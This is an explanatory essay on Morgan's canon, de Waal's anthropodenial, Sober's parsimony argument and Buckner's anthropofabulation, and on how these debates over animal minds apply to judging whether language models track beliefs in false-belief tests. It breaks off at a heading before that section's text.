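# Anthropodenial, anthropofabulation and human cognition as the yardstick for explaining AI behaviour

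## Ranking explanations by their distance from human thought

When an animal or a machine does something that looks intelligent, one explanation usually credits it with a process that people recognise in themselves, such as reasoning or understanding, while another appeals to something "lower" or "simpler", such as habit, association or pattern matching. Psychologists who study animals have ranked explanations this way since the 1890s, and many hold that researchers should accept the lower one unless evidence rules it out. Researchers now rank explanations of artificial intelligence in much the same way. Critics object that the ranking often reflects little except how far a process is from human thought, and that this distance is a poor guide to what a system can do.

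### One answer and three explanations

A boy called Maxi helps his mother put chocolate in the blue cupboard. While he is out playing, she moves it to the green cupboard. Where will Maxi look when he comes home? The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner put a version of this question to children in the early 1980s. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the three- and four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, but 57% of those aged four to six did, as did 86% of those aged six to nine.

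The correct answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi did not see the chocolate move and so falsely believes it is still there. Psychologists use such stories to test for theory of mind, the capacity to represent what others see, want or believe and use this to predict their behaviour. A child shows this capacity when she says Maxi will look in the blue cupboard even though she knows the chocolate is in the green one.

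Suppose a language model reads the story and answers "the blue cupboard". A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Given the words "the capital of France is", for example, it assigns a high probability to "Paris".

The model may have answered the question about Maxi correctly by representing his belief. It would then track where he thinks the chocolate is separately from where it really is, and use his version to answer questions about him. Or it may have learned a rule that links situations to behaviour, such as "people look for things where they last saw them", which gives the right answer without any notion of belief. Or it may reproduce word patterns. Its training text contains many stories in which one person leaves and another moves an object, and the sentence about where the absent person looks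 tends to end with the old location. All three explanations assume the same training on text but differ over what the model learned from it.

A single correct answer is not enough to decide between these explanations. Psychologists distinguish performance, how well a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, from competence, its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) illustrate the difference with one student who passes by cheating and another who knows the subject but fails from nerves. Language models can also fail at a task despite having the competence for it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model trained only to predict text, which cannot answer a false-belief question in the required format but still assigns a higher probability to the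 correct ending than to the wrong one.

To choose between the explanations, researchers vary the story or look inside the model. The best evidence that models rely on word patterns comes from varying the story. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the psychologist Tomer Ullman took a story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and made the bag transparent, so the character can see the popcorn and has no false belief. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, passed the original story but failed many altered versions of this kind.

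Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a similar weakness in some of the 17 openly available models they tested on 192 versions of the false-belief story. A 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 answered 94% of the false-belief questions correctly when the question contained the word "thinks". With the same wording, it scored only 19% when the character had watched the object move and so had a true belief. Writers mostly use "thinks" when a belief differs from the facts, so the word alone may lead a model to answer with the old location. The team concludes only that learned associations with this word can help or disrupt whatever reasoning the models do, not that the models lack theory of mind.

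Evidence for the belief explanation comes largely from mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal computations that produce it. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue". When asked what Anna thinks, the models answered "blue". The researchers then replaced only one small slice of the internal state with the corresponding slice from a parallel case in which the value was red, and the answer changed to "red". They also found a separate part of the computation that selects whether a question draws on Anna's belief or on reality. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced a related process in larger models. When the text states that one character can see what another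 does, the model goes back to the observed character's action and uses it to update the observer's belief.

Recent models also behave more like people on some tests of what others know. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a game in which a player decides whether to give up half a point to tell a teammate what is in a container. This is worthwhile only if the teammate's information is out of date. Models from before mid-2025 did no better than chance when they had to act without writing out any reasoning, whereas the most recent ones matched the ten human players on tasks about what others know. These recent models did worse when there were extra changes in what the characters knew, but extra irrelevant events had no consistent effect. This pattern is easier to explain if the models track beliefs than if they match surface wording.

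Word patterns therefore explain a good deal about older and smaller models and much less about recent ones. Rule-following is harder to exclude. A mechanism that looks up what a character saw and answers accordingly can be described as representing the character's belief, but also as following a rule about seeing and searching. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the state they found should be called a belief. Researchers studying chimpanzees have faced the same problem for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* cites the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, who granted that theory of mind and learned behavioural rules both fitted the experiments. They preferred theory of mind because it covered all the results at once, while the other explanation needed a new rule for each.

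Tomasello and Call gave a reason that doesn't depend on ranking explanations as higher or lower, but much of the writing on language models frames the choice differently. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, describe a doubt over whether correct answers reflect "genuine mentalization or shallow heuristics". Ackerman contrasts "low-level heuristics" with the tracking of mental states, and Prakash and colleagues ask whether models learn a "systematic solution" or rely on "superficial statistical association". In each pair, one option is clearly better to have. An experimenter can at least check one sense of "systematic" by testing whether the same mechanism works across many stories. "Genuine", "shallow" and "low-level" are left undefined, and could refer to how widely a method works, how much computation it takes or how closely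 it resembles what people do.

### Morgan's canon

The habit of ranking goes back to C. Lloyd Morgan (1852–1936), a British psychologist who distrusted the anecdotes about clever animals on which his contemporaries relied. He stated his rule at a congress in 1892 and published it in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* two years later. It says that "in no case may we interpret an action as the outcome of the exercise ..." if "one which stands lower in the psychological scale" would account for it. Applying this rule, now known as Morgan's canon, requires first deciding which faculties are higher. *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* (Curry, 2023) explains that Morgan put automatic behaviour at the bottom, behaviour that experience can shape in the middle, and abstract reasoning of the human kind at the top.

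Many scientists have valued the canon as a guard against anthropomorphism, which means attributing human characteristics to something non-human on insufficient evidence. People do this readily. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed volunteers a film of plain shapes moving about, and almost all described the shapes in human terms, as fighting or chasing one another. The canon discourages such descriptions, but Morgan later added that it does not exclude a higher process where there is independent evidence that the animal has it. An experiment like the one with Anna's cup may provide such evidence, because it examines the process directly instead of leaving it to be inferred from the answer.

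Morgan acknowledged that his scale was based on the psychologist's own mind, the only one a psychologist knows first-hand and so the one he has to judge all others by. He compared the psychologist to a chronometer trying to work out what drives other timepieces. It would assume that they all had a mainspring like its own, and would be wrong about a kitchen clock that runs on weights and a pendulum.

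### Three assumptions in the ranking

Ranking explanations by human-likeness assumes that the human process is known, that distance from it can be measured, and that explanations further from it should rank lower. The argument over the ranking is about these three assumptions, and someone may accept one and reject the others.

Psychologists disagree about what thinking about Maxi's belief consists of, though it seems obvious that people do it to answer the question about him. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) lists several proposals. People may hold something like a theory of how mental states cause actions and reason backwards from the action. They may imagine themselves in the other person's place and see what they would decide. Or they may go straight from observable features to a mental state, with little reasoning in between.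 This last proposal looks a lot like the rule-based explanation that is supposed to rank below the human one.

Karin-D'Arcy (2005), in *The Modern Role of Morgan's Canon in Comparative Psychology*, considers a driver who moves off when the light turns green. The driver may understand that the cross traffic has stopped, may be following a learned script for traffic lights, or may only have learned that other drivers honk at anyone who waits. An observer cannot tell which from watching the car, and more than one may be at work. Karin-D'Arcy defends the canon and uses the case to urge caution in interpreting behaviour. The case also shows that "what a human does" can refer to several processes at different heights on the scale.

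Even if the human process were settled, distance from it would be hard to measure. Morgan thought it likely that the faculties of animals vary independently, so that a dog might exceed a person in the lowest faculty and fall short in the higher ones. It is unclear what single distance from the human mind such a dog would have. Language models raise the same problem, because how close they are to people can depend on what is measured. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave false-belief stories to 41 openly available models, all small compared with the leading systems. The best model answered 74.5% correctly, against 82.7% for people, and what the character had seen affected people's answers more than those of any model. But people also leaned towards attributing a false belief when the question contained "thinks", and the size of that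 bias fell well within the range found among the models.

Even if a process differs from human thought, calling it "lower" requires a separate argument. Morgan argued from evolution that higher faculties develop out of lower precursors, so an animal may have only the precursors. But a language model gets its abilities from training on human writing, not from that line of descent, and his argument doesn't imply that such training must produce simpler faculties before more complex ones.

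Arithmetic shows that a more human process can be a less sophisticated one. Hu and colleagues ask two separate questions about a model that multiplies: whether it gets the same results as people, and whether it uses the same method. A lookup table of stored answers would be a poor method, yet they acknowledge that people sometimes use one, as anyone who has memorised the times tables does. A pocket calculator works in binary and can multiply numbers that appear in no table, so its method is less limited than recall, though less like human thought.

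### Four views of the human standard

Anthropocentrism, the opposite of anthropomorphism, means using humans as the standard for other minds without adequate reason. In the mirror test, an experimenter marks an animal's forehead and watches whether the animal touches the mark when it sees its reflection. Millière and Rathkopf point out that an animal may fail because it doesn't want to remove the mark. An experimenter who assumed that every animal would want the mark gone, as a person might, would mistake indifference for a lack of self-recognition.

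There are four views on how much of the human standard to keep. The primatologist Frans de Waal accused scientists of anthropodenial, a blindness to humanlike traits in other animals and to animal-like traits in ourselves. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that they commit anthropofabulation by measuring other minds against an exaggerated view of what people can do. Defenders of the human standard reply that people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and that language models learn from what people have written. Others, including Millière and Rathkopf, would judge machines in their own terms. They hold that a method which works reliably across new cases counts as real competence, no matter how much it differs from the human one. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the refusal to accept this.

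## De Waal on denying humanlike traits

Frans de Waal, who worked with chimpanzees at the Yerkes research centre, thought that scientists feared anthropomorphism so much that they made the opposite mistake. He named this mistake anthropodenial in a magazine essay, *Are we in anthropodenial?* (1997). A scientist who makes it may be blind to "the humanlike characteristics of other animals" and, for example, refuse to credit a chimpanzee with a plan. Scientists can also be blind to "the animal-like characteristics of ourselves", as when they refuse to see how much human politics resembles the alliances and power struggles of a chimpanzee colony.

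De Waal traced the habit of denying that animals have humanlike traits to René Descartes, who held that humans had souls and animals were automatons. Charles Darwin's theory of evolution made this view hard to maintain. If humans descended from automatons, then either they are automatons too or someone has to explain how they became so different.

### Georgia and Binti Jua

Georgia, a chimpanzee at Yerkes, used to ambush visitors. When she saw them coming, she filled her mouth with water from a tap, mingled with the rest of the colony and waited, for minutes if necessary, until the visitors were close enough to spray. De Waal once caught her doing this, looked her in the eye, pointed, and told her in Dutch that he had seen her. She stepped back, let some of the water dribble out and swallowed the rest. He concluded that she had sensed he knew what she was up to. A behaviourist, who explains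 behaviour by past rewards and punishments, would leave out the plan and the mischief and say that Georgia sprayed people because their shrieks had rewarded her for it before.

De Waal accepted that a scientist might reasonably decline to discuss the inner life of animals, but only if they did the same for humans. He complained that hardly anyone explains people this way.

De Waal made the same complaint about a case that had been in the news. In 1996 a three-year-old boy fell 20 feet into the primate exhibit at Brookfield Zoo near Chicago. Binti Jua, an eight-year-old gorilla, picked him up, sat cradling him and patting his back, then carried him to a doorway and laid him down. Some scientists warned against calling this compassion. They suggested that her maternal instinct might have misfired, because people had raised her and taught her parental skills with a stuffed animal. De Waal asked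 his readers to imagine a person who rescues a dog hit by a car. The rescuer may have grown up around a kennel and earned praise for being kind to animals, yet everyone would still call the rescue an act of caring. De Waal also doubted that Binti's instinct had misfired, because she had her own 17-month-old infant on her back and was unlikely to mistake a blond boy in sneakers for a young gorilla.

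The comparison shows that an unusual upbringing can't by itself disqualify Binti's act. It doesn't show her motive, which de Waal said he didn't claim to know. He needed a reason to expect that gorillas and people work alike to go from treating them equally to explaining their behaviour the same way.

### Two kinds of parsimony

That reason was a version of parsimony, the principle that an explanation should assume as little as possible. Sceptics usually appeal to parsimony to argue against sympathy in apes. De Waal replied that there are two kinds of parsimony, which *De Waal notes*, a set of university course notes on his work, calls cognitive and evolutionary. Cognitive parsimony means explaining behaviour by the lowest mental capacities that will do, as Morgan's canon requires. Evolutionary parsimony, as the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick explains in *Against Morgan's Canon*, means positing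 as few separate evolutionary changes as possible. Denying that a gorilla feels sympathy avoids assuming a higher capacity, but it adds a difference between gorillas and humans, two closely related species that behave in the same way.

De Waal developed the argument for philosophers in *Anthropomorphism and Anthropodenial* (1999), turning it into a claim about the burden of proof. He concluded that we should "adopt cognitive similarity as the default position" for humans and their close relatives (quoted by Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss in *Assumptions in animal cognition research*).

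The reasoning comes from cladistics, the method by which biologists reconstruct family trees from shared traits. Sparrows and robins have wings and crocodiles don't. If the common ancestor of all three was wingless, a tree that puts sparrows and robins together needs wings to evolve only once, while a tree that puts robins with crocodiles needs at least two changes. Biologists prefer the tree with fewer changes. The philosopher Elliott Sober showed how the same count applies to minds in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* (2000). Take consolation as the example, since de Waal had seen chimpanzees put an arm around the victim of an attack:

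1. Humans and chimpanzees both console. In humans the cause is sympathy; call it M. Some other mechanism, A, could produce the same behaviour.
2. An earlier ancestor of both species did not console, and so had neither M nor A.
3. If chimpanzees have M, one change is enough. M evolved once, before the two lines split, and both inherited it.
4. If chimpanzees have A, there must have been at least two changes, one that led to M in humans and another that led to A in chimpanzees.
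5. The hypothesis that chimpanzees have M needs fewer changes, so it is the more parsimonious.

### What shared ancestry can support

It is fair to ask why nature should respect the smaller number. Sober's answer is that parsimony matters here only so far as it reflects likelihood, which in statistics means the probability that a hypothesis gives to what we observe. He makes three assumptions. A descendant is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it than if its ancestor lacked it. No change is certain or impossible. And lineages evolve independently once they have split. From these it follows that

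Pr(humans have M | chimpanzees have M) > Pr(humans have M | chimpanzees have A).

The fact that humans have M is therefore evidence that chimpanzees have it too, though how strong this evidence is remains open. Sober returned to the point in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (2018). He agreed with de Waal about the count of changes but doubted that it makes the humanlike hypothesis the more probable one. The human case only raises the hypothesis's probability. A rise from 10% to 20%, for example, would satisfy the inequality but leave the hypothesis probably false.

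This modest support disappears in some conditions. It requires the behaviour to be homologous, meaning that both species inherited it from a common ancestor. If other species on the intervening branches lack the behaviour, it probably evolved twice, and supposing that it evolved with two different mechanisms adds no further evolutionary change. This is why nobody should infer the motives of slave-making ants from those of human slave-owners. Known differences in the nervous system can also remove the support. If the behaviour depends on one physical state in humans and a different one in the other species, both hypotheses have to include that change, so they assume the same number of changes.

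Counting evolutionary changes also gives a tie for theory of mind. Suppose that an animal must be able to have beliefs about the world before it can have beliefs about what others believe. If chimpanzees have both abilities, each evolved once before the human and chimpanzee lines split. If they have only the first, the second evolved later, in the human line. Both cases require two changes. Under Morgan's canon, we would deny chimpanzees the second ability, but on Sober's count, we should have no opinion until they do something they couldn't do with beliefs about the world alone.

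De Waal thought the strength of the default depends on how close a species is to us. *As Smart Emotional Apes We're Not Alone So Let's Get Over It* quotes him as writing that anthropomorphism and anthropodenial are "inversely related". The closer a species is to us, the more a human comparison helps and the more dangerous it is to reject it. The comparison becomes riskier as species become more distant. One of his reasons was that we can more easily imagine the world of an animal with senses like ours. An ape's senses are essentially human, but a bat perceives by echoes, and the star-nosed mole feels its way through mud with 22 tentacles around its nostrils.

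Sober's analysis gives a second reason. He assigns each branch of a family tree a number for how strongly the trait at one end is correlated with the trait at the other, then multiplies the numbers along the path between two species to get their correlation. If two close relatives each have a branch of 0.9 from their common ancestor, their correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The path to a more distant relative might run through branches of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.72, which gives a correlation of about 0.52. The rule depends on traits changing at similar rates in different branches, which Sober says is often assumed but need not be true.

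### Anthropomorphism as a source of tests

De Waal mostly used anthropomorphism to find hypotheses, which didn't require the default. An observer who suspects that some chimpanzees "deceive" others, for instance by giving a false alarm to distract attention from stolen food, can work out what would count as deception and look for it. In the 1999 paper he called this heuristic anthropomorphism. He also wanted it to be animal-centred, which means looking at behaviour from the animal's point of view rather than asking what a person would feel in its place.

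Primatologists know from long observation that rhesus monkeys bare their teeth when intimidated and that this grin signals submission, though a zoo visitor would take it for delight. Aliya Dewey, in *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy as Friendly Competitors*, describes a procedure for adapting human explanations to animals. It starts with the explanation we would give for a person, "she smiles to show that she is happy", and applies it to the monkey. If the evidence contradicts the result, as it does when the grinning monkey promptly retreats, we change as little of the explanation as we can. Here we replace "happy" with "submissive" and keep the idea that the expression communicates something.

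### Objections and replies

The psychologist Clive Wynne rejects even this reformed version. In *What are Animals?* he argues that anthropomorphism explains behaviour by private mental states that science can't observe, and that naming such a state explains nothing. His example is a dog that cowers when its owner comes home to something broken, which owners call remorse. Wynne noticed that puppies don't cower until someone has scolded them over damage at least once, and that a sensitive dog may cower over damage it did not do. He suggests instead that the dog has learned, through Pavlovian conditioning, to associate broken objects with scolding. He says this account makes predictions, whereas "there is no science of remorse".

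De Waal's charge of a double standard doesn't apply to Wynne, who thinks "remorse" is an empty explanation for people as well. But Wynne's own observations count against his claim that the explanation can't be tested. If dogs felt remorse, they should cower over what they had done but not over what another dog had done. He reports that some dogs don't make this distinction, which is evidence against the remorse hypothesis. Fitzpatrick adds that physics includes many things nobody observes directly, such as the Higgs boson, and that psychologists can likewise define a mental state by its causes and effects.

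Some later work meets Wynne's demand for experiments. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Anthropomorphism Is Not a Scientific Sin* reports a lecture in which de Waal described research on prairie voles, which live in pairs. Experimenters took a female to another room, gave her a shock and returned her. Her mate often stayed close and groomed her, but responded little if she had been taken away but not shocked. Blocking the effects of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, removed the response. De Waal ruled out learning because the team tested each vole only once, though that excludes only learning during the experiment. He also distinguished emotions, which show in the voice and body, from feelings, which he agreed scientists may be unable to assess.

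Daniel Povinelli, a psychologist who ran over two hundred studies, many of them on chimpanzees, objected to the evolutionary argument itself, on the grounds that related species can behave alike for different reasons. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, point out that some bats use echolocation although their closest living relatives do not, and nobody thinks this is a problem for evolutionary theory. They propose that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could already recognise patterns in behaviour and predict what would follow, and that humans kept this ability and later gained the ability to reinterpret the same behaviour in terms of what others see, want and believe. If so, Georgia may have reacted to a stare and a pointing finger because of what usually follows them, with no idea that de Waal knew anything.

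In *Of apes & men* (2004), Povinelli admitted that he seemed to be applying a double standard, since he explained near-identical behaviour differently in people and chimpanzees. In reply, he asked readers to imagine the common ancestor as an intelligent animal without any notion of minds, one line of whose descendants acquired language, tripled its brain size and began to reason about things it couldn't see. People and chimpanzees would still share the ancestor's abilities, so their everyday behaviour would look much as it does now. He also had evidence that their behaviour sometimes differs. In one experiment, a chimpanzee could beg for food from a person with a blindfold over her eyes or from another with a blindfold over her mouth. Two-year-old children gestured to the person who could see them, but his chimpanzees showed no such preference.

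Povinelli proposes that one ability evolved before the split and the other after it, which is the tie in Sober's count. De Waal's default therefore gives no reason to reject the proposal, and the dispute depends on whether chimpanzees do things that only an understanding of minds would explain. The rapid change that Povinelli describes in the human line would also lower the number on the human branch and weaken every inference from people to other animals. But none of this supports assuming difference by default. Povinelli stipulates his scenario and calls it plausible, not proven.

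Andrews and Huss examine that opposite default, and use the word anthropectomy for the mistake of denying human traits to animals that have them. Researchers usually take "animals lack this trait" as the null hypothesis, the assumption that stands until the data reject it. Students learn that wrongly rejecting a null hypothesis (a Type I error) is worse than failing to reject a false one (a Type II error). Andrews and Huss reply that "failing to reject" can mean two different things. A researcher may simply have no opinion, which is safer than making a false claim but doesn't amount to saying that animals lack the trait. Or the researcher may go on to assert that animals lack it, and if that is wrong, the error is just as bad as wrongly asserting that they have it. They quote a paper Povinelli co-wrote that makes this kind of assertion, saying of the human ability to reinterpret the world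 that other animals "didn't (and still don't) get it".

Their argument also counts against de Waal, though they share his view that the field is biased. They say that the logic of testing favours neither null hypothesis, and that assuming similarity by default needs as much justification as assuming difference. *Assessing Frans de Waal's Assessment of Animal Intelligence*, an opinion article in The Scientist, says more bluntly that de Waal treated the continuity of human and animal minds as a fact to illustrate rather than a hypothesis to test. For great apes, he can at least draw on Sober's argument from ancestry, within its limits.

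### Machines without a common ancestor

Some writers on AI have adopted de Waal's term. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) observes that most scientists attribute signs of feeling in language models to people's tendency to anthropomorphise. It warns that dismissing all behavioural evidence for this reason "risks throwing the baby out with the bathwater", and cites anthropodenial as the corresponding mistake about animals. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* draws on de Waal's history of his field, in which experts doubted Jane Goodall's report that chimpanzees used tools, but later found tool use in elephants, dolphins, crabs and birds.

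The history is a fair warning against confident denial, but it can't supply the missing premise. People and neural networks have no common ancestor, so there is no evolutionary tree on which to count changes. Sober wrote in 2000 that people build computers to produce certain behaviour, which arguably gives no reason to think that the underlying processes resemble ours. He grouped computers with extraterrestrials. We may still attribute mental states to them, but we have to argue from their behaviour and can't extrapolate from our own case.

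But Sober also said that ancestry is only one kind of common cause. Students of the same teacher resemble one another without being related, because they acquire shared traits through learning rather than genes. He wrote this long before large language models existed, but it suggests a possible repair to de Waal's argument. Perhaps training on human text connects a model's processes with ours as a common ancestor would.

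Under Sober's inequality, this would require a human process to make the same process more likely in the model. Ancestors pass on genes that help build the mechanism itself, but a model receives only people's words, and training rewards it for predicting those words, not for using the process that the writer used. If two human processes would have led to the same text, training on that text can't favour one of them. The inference therefore depends on the traces that a process leaves in writing, and is stronger for working through an algebra problem on paper, which leaves many, than for recognising a friend's face, which leaves almost none beyond the friend's name.

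Training on human text also makes word patterns a rival explanation for a model's humanlike behaviour, which they never were for the apes. A language model has learned from countless descriptions of jokes, remorse and pain, whereas Georgia had not read about practical jokes. This training makes a model resemble us, but it can also make the resemblance less informative. The 2024 paper on pain and pleasure discusses a related proposal, that we should think of a chatbot as playing the role of a human character.

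*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) comes close to the repaired argument without endorsing it. People tend to reason better when the content of a problem fits what they already believe, and the language models in the study showed a similar bias. The paper suggests that the models may have picked up this bias by imitation, as people may partly pick it up from one another, or that people and models may have developed it separately because it is useful. Most situations that people meet are believable, and so is most of the text that models have to predict.

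The second explanation is convergence, which would give a reason to expect similarity without inheritance, although examples from biology suggest caution about how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of wings, which evolved separately in birds, bats and insects. All are rigid enough to produce lift, but a bat's wing consists of extended fingers and an insect's is an outgrowth of its outer skeleton. Convergence on a function thus does not show that the mechanism is the same, and the explanations of the model's answer about Maxi differ over the mechanism. The encyclopedia also cites the philosopher Paul Griffiths, who argues that convergence is harder to establish than common descent because researchers must first show that two species faced the same problem. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) argues that a child learning a language and a GPT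 model in training are solving different learning problems, even if both end up able to do the same task.

There is some evidence that language models resemble the brain internally. The paper on content effects cites work in which language models predicted nearly all the explainable variation in the brain's responses to sentences. That is more similarity than the wings analogy suggests, but a model may predict well because it represents some of the same information as the brain, even if it uses that information differently. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* similarly argues that a system can behave as people do without being a model of human cognition, though a true model should behave that way. Nobody studies jets to learn how birds fly, since we know from other evidence that birds don't burn jet fuel.

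Text training and convergence are therefore reasons to take a humanlike explanation seriously, but how far they apply varies from task to task. Neither justifies the default that de Waal claimed for apes. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reaches a partly similar position from the ordinary practice of attributing beliefs and desires. It holds that this practice gives some grounds, which can be overridden, for attributing them to language models, though it asks for much more caution about consciousness. But the practice evolved among people. Povinelli and Vonk doubted that it was reliable for chimpanzees, and *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that fluent language is an especially powerful cue for attributing a mind, because until recently almost everything that conversed had a human one.

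De Waal's rule about distance is also hard to apply to language models. He could treat kinship, similar senses and similar behaviour as one scale because they usually go together in animals. A language model is further from us by descent than the star-nosed mole, which would make anthropomorphism the main danger, but its use of language is closer to ours than any ape's. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the cautious side. It allows that an AI might have a mind very unlike ours, but says that familiar analogies from behaviour might then be unreliable guides to it.

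His advice about hypotheses applies to AI much better, because it doesn't depend on ancestry. A researcher can suppose that a model tracks what Anna believes, work out what else would then be true, and look inside the model to check, as Steele and colleagues did. As with the rhesus grin, the researcher also has to know the system's history, which for a language model means what it was trained on and what that training rewarded. Binti's case applies less strongly, but the fact that a model learned something from its training doesn't by itself rule out a humanlike explanation, any more than the fact that people raised Binti does, since people learn much of their own reasoning from others.

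The other half of de Waal's definition, blindness to what is animal-like in ourselves, also doesn't depend on a common ancestor. Someone who dismisses a model's answer as mere association may be similarly blind to how often people answer by association.

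## Buckner on inflated pictures of human ability

De Waal thought that people overlook what is animal-like in themselves. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), Cameron Buckner criticises a separate mistake that involves a similar oversight. He argues that scientists often define a mental capacity by an exaggerated picture of human thought. When animals fall short of that picture, scientists conclude that they lack the capacity, without noticing that most people fall short of it too. Buckner calls this mistake anthropofabulation. The word combines anthropocentrism with confabulation, which means giving a sincere but false account of one's memories or reasons.

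### From anthropocentrism to anthropofabulation

Buckner distinguishes three forms of anthropocentrism. Methodological anthropocentrism is the bias of testing animals on tasks that people do well and ignoring what the animals are good at in their own environments. Evaluative anthropocentrism is the tendency to find animals intelligent or interesting only when they behave like us. Semantic anthropocentrism means making a vague term, such as "theory of mind", precise by requiring human-level ability. Buckner compares this with deciding how few hairs make someone bald. A person who has just thought of Patrick Stewart may set a lower number than one who has just thought of Cher.

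A researcher can avoid one form of anthropocentrism and still fall into another. Povinelli denies that the human mind is "the gold standard against which other minds must be judged", and objects to treating chimpanzees as duller, less talkative people. Buckner reads this as a rejection of methodological and evaluative anthropocentrism. But he thinks Povinelli repeatedly falls into semantic anthropocentrism, because Povinelli's definition of theory of mind requires a human level of ability.

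Anthropofabulation requires both a human-level definition and an exaggerated view of what people typically do. People easily form such views because they tend to overrate their own memory and reasoning. Buckner also cites Bertram Malle, Joshua Knobe and Sarah Nelson, who reviewed dozens of studies and found that people are more likely to explain their own behaviour by beliefs and desires, and other people's by background, personality or circumstances. He suggests that when we compare ourselves with animals, we may likewise credit ourselves with thought and treat the animals as automata that react to their situation.

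### The dispute over chimpanzees

Buckner's main example is the question of whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, which three decades of experiments had failed to settle. In one experiment that Povinelli describes, a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee competed for two pieces of food, one of which was behind a barrier where only the subordinate could see it. Once released, the subordinate tended to head for the hidden piece, perhaps because it understood that its rival couldn't see that food. Povinelli replied that the subordinate may simply have known to avoid food in the open when a dominant animal is about to come in.

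Both sides agree that chimpanzees often respond well to what others can see when they compete, and mostly fail to do so when they have to cooperate. They disagree over whether this shows that chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, whom *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* quotes, answer with "a definite yes" on a broad definition of the term, but say the answer might be no if it means understanding false beliefs. Povinelli and his colleague Derek Penn require the ability to represent a mental state explicitly and to reason about what it causes across very different situations. Even repeated success in competition over food can't satisfy that definition. Buckner concludes that the dispute is partly about words but not merely verbal, because definitions can help or hinder research.

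Penn and Povinelli tried to be more exact by introducing the notation *ms* for a state inside one animal that carries information about another's mental state. They say it does so if it varies with the other's state "in a generally reliable manner". The definition doesn't specify how reliable it must be, or in how many kinds of situation. Requiring perfect reliability would be too strict, since most philosophers hold that nothing counts as a representation unless it can sometimes be wrong.

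A high error rate need not reflect poor ability either. Buckner gives the example of a subordinate animal judging whether a dominant one is angry. Running away needlessly does it little harm, but missing real anger may get it killed. With invented harms of 1 for a needless flight and 99 for a missed sign of anger, running away is the better choice when 99*p* > 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the dominant is angry. That holds whenever *p* is above 1%. An animal that ran from every 5% risk would be acting sensibly, even though it would be wrong 19 times out of 20.

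Buckner extends the notation with plus signs to show how much reliability a definition requires. Suppose that apes correctly track what another individual can see 70% of the time, typical adults 85% and the best adults 97%. These numbers and the bars in the table are also invented.

| Notation | Reliability required | Invented bar | Who meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ms | Left vague | 65% | Apes, typical adults and the best adults |
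| ms+ | Typical human performance | 80% | Typical adults and the best adults |
| ms++ | The highest range of human performance | 95% | Only the best adults |

The 95% bar excludes apes and most people. A sceptic who imagines that typical adults score 97% will mistake this bar for the ordinary human level, which is anthropofabulation. The 80% bar also excludes apes, but typical adults meet it, so it involves only semantic anthropocentrism.

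Real figures of this kind would be hard to get. Turner and Felisberti (2017), in *Measuring Mindreading*, report that many standard tests show ceiling effects in typical adults, meaning they are too easy to separate one adult from another. If typical and exceptional adults both score close to 100%, the test can't show which of them a definition describes.

Povinelli and Vonk replied to an earlier version of the complaint that they had always treated theory of mind as a matter of degree. One species might represent what others see without representing what they believe. Buckner accepts that they would count this as theory of mind, but points out that animals can also differ in how reliably, and in how many contexts, they track a single mental state such as seeing. He says Povinelli and Vonk have always set the standard for this at the top of the human range.

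### Scope and power

Buckner proposes choosing between definitions by weighing scope against power. A term's scope is the number of cases it applies to. Its power depends on how many generalisations it supports about those cases and how much they explain.

In the invented example, the 95% bar gives "theory of mind" a good deal of power, because anyone who meets it will almost always know what others can see, and we can predict a lot about their behaviour from this. But the term then has little scope, because it covers only a few exceptional adults and leaves out how apes and most people get along with others. Lowering the bar to 80% loses some power but brings in typical adults, which seems worthwhile. Lowering it to 65% brings in apes too, but we can then predict less about each individual the term covers.

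Whether that last step is worthwhile depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Someone who asks what makes humans unique has a reason to stop at 80%. A researcher who asks whether living in large dominance hierarchies favours social understanding, or who wants an animal model of a human disorder, needs a term that covers several species. Buckner thinks these interests are at least as legitimate as the interest in human uniqueness. He objects to sceptics who call their own definition the only "genuine" one without comparing its scope and power with those of others.

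Sceptics can reply that the broader definition has little power, because the experiments behind it can't distinguish real theory of mind from behaviour that only looks like it. Buckner answers that this assumes what they need to prove, since the chimpanzee's success counts as mere imitation only if their definition is right. He adds that they label whatever doesn't meet their definition "behaviour-reading", a category so loose that it can be used to explain nearly any result after the fact. This is a fair complaint, but it also applies to those who credit apes with theory of mind, since Buckner grants that they are rarely explicit about what they mean by the term.

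### Povinelli's concession and his defence

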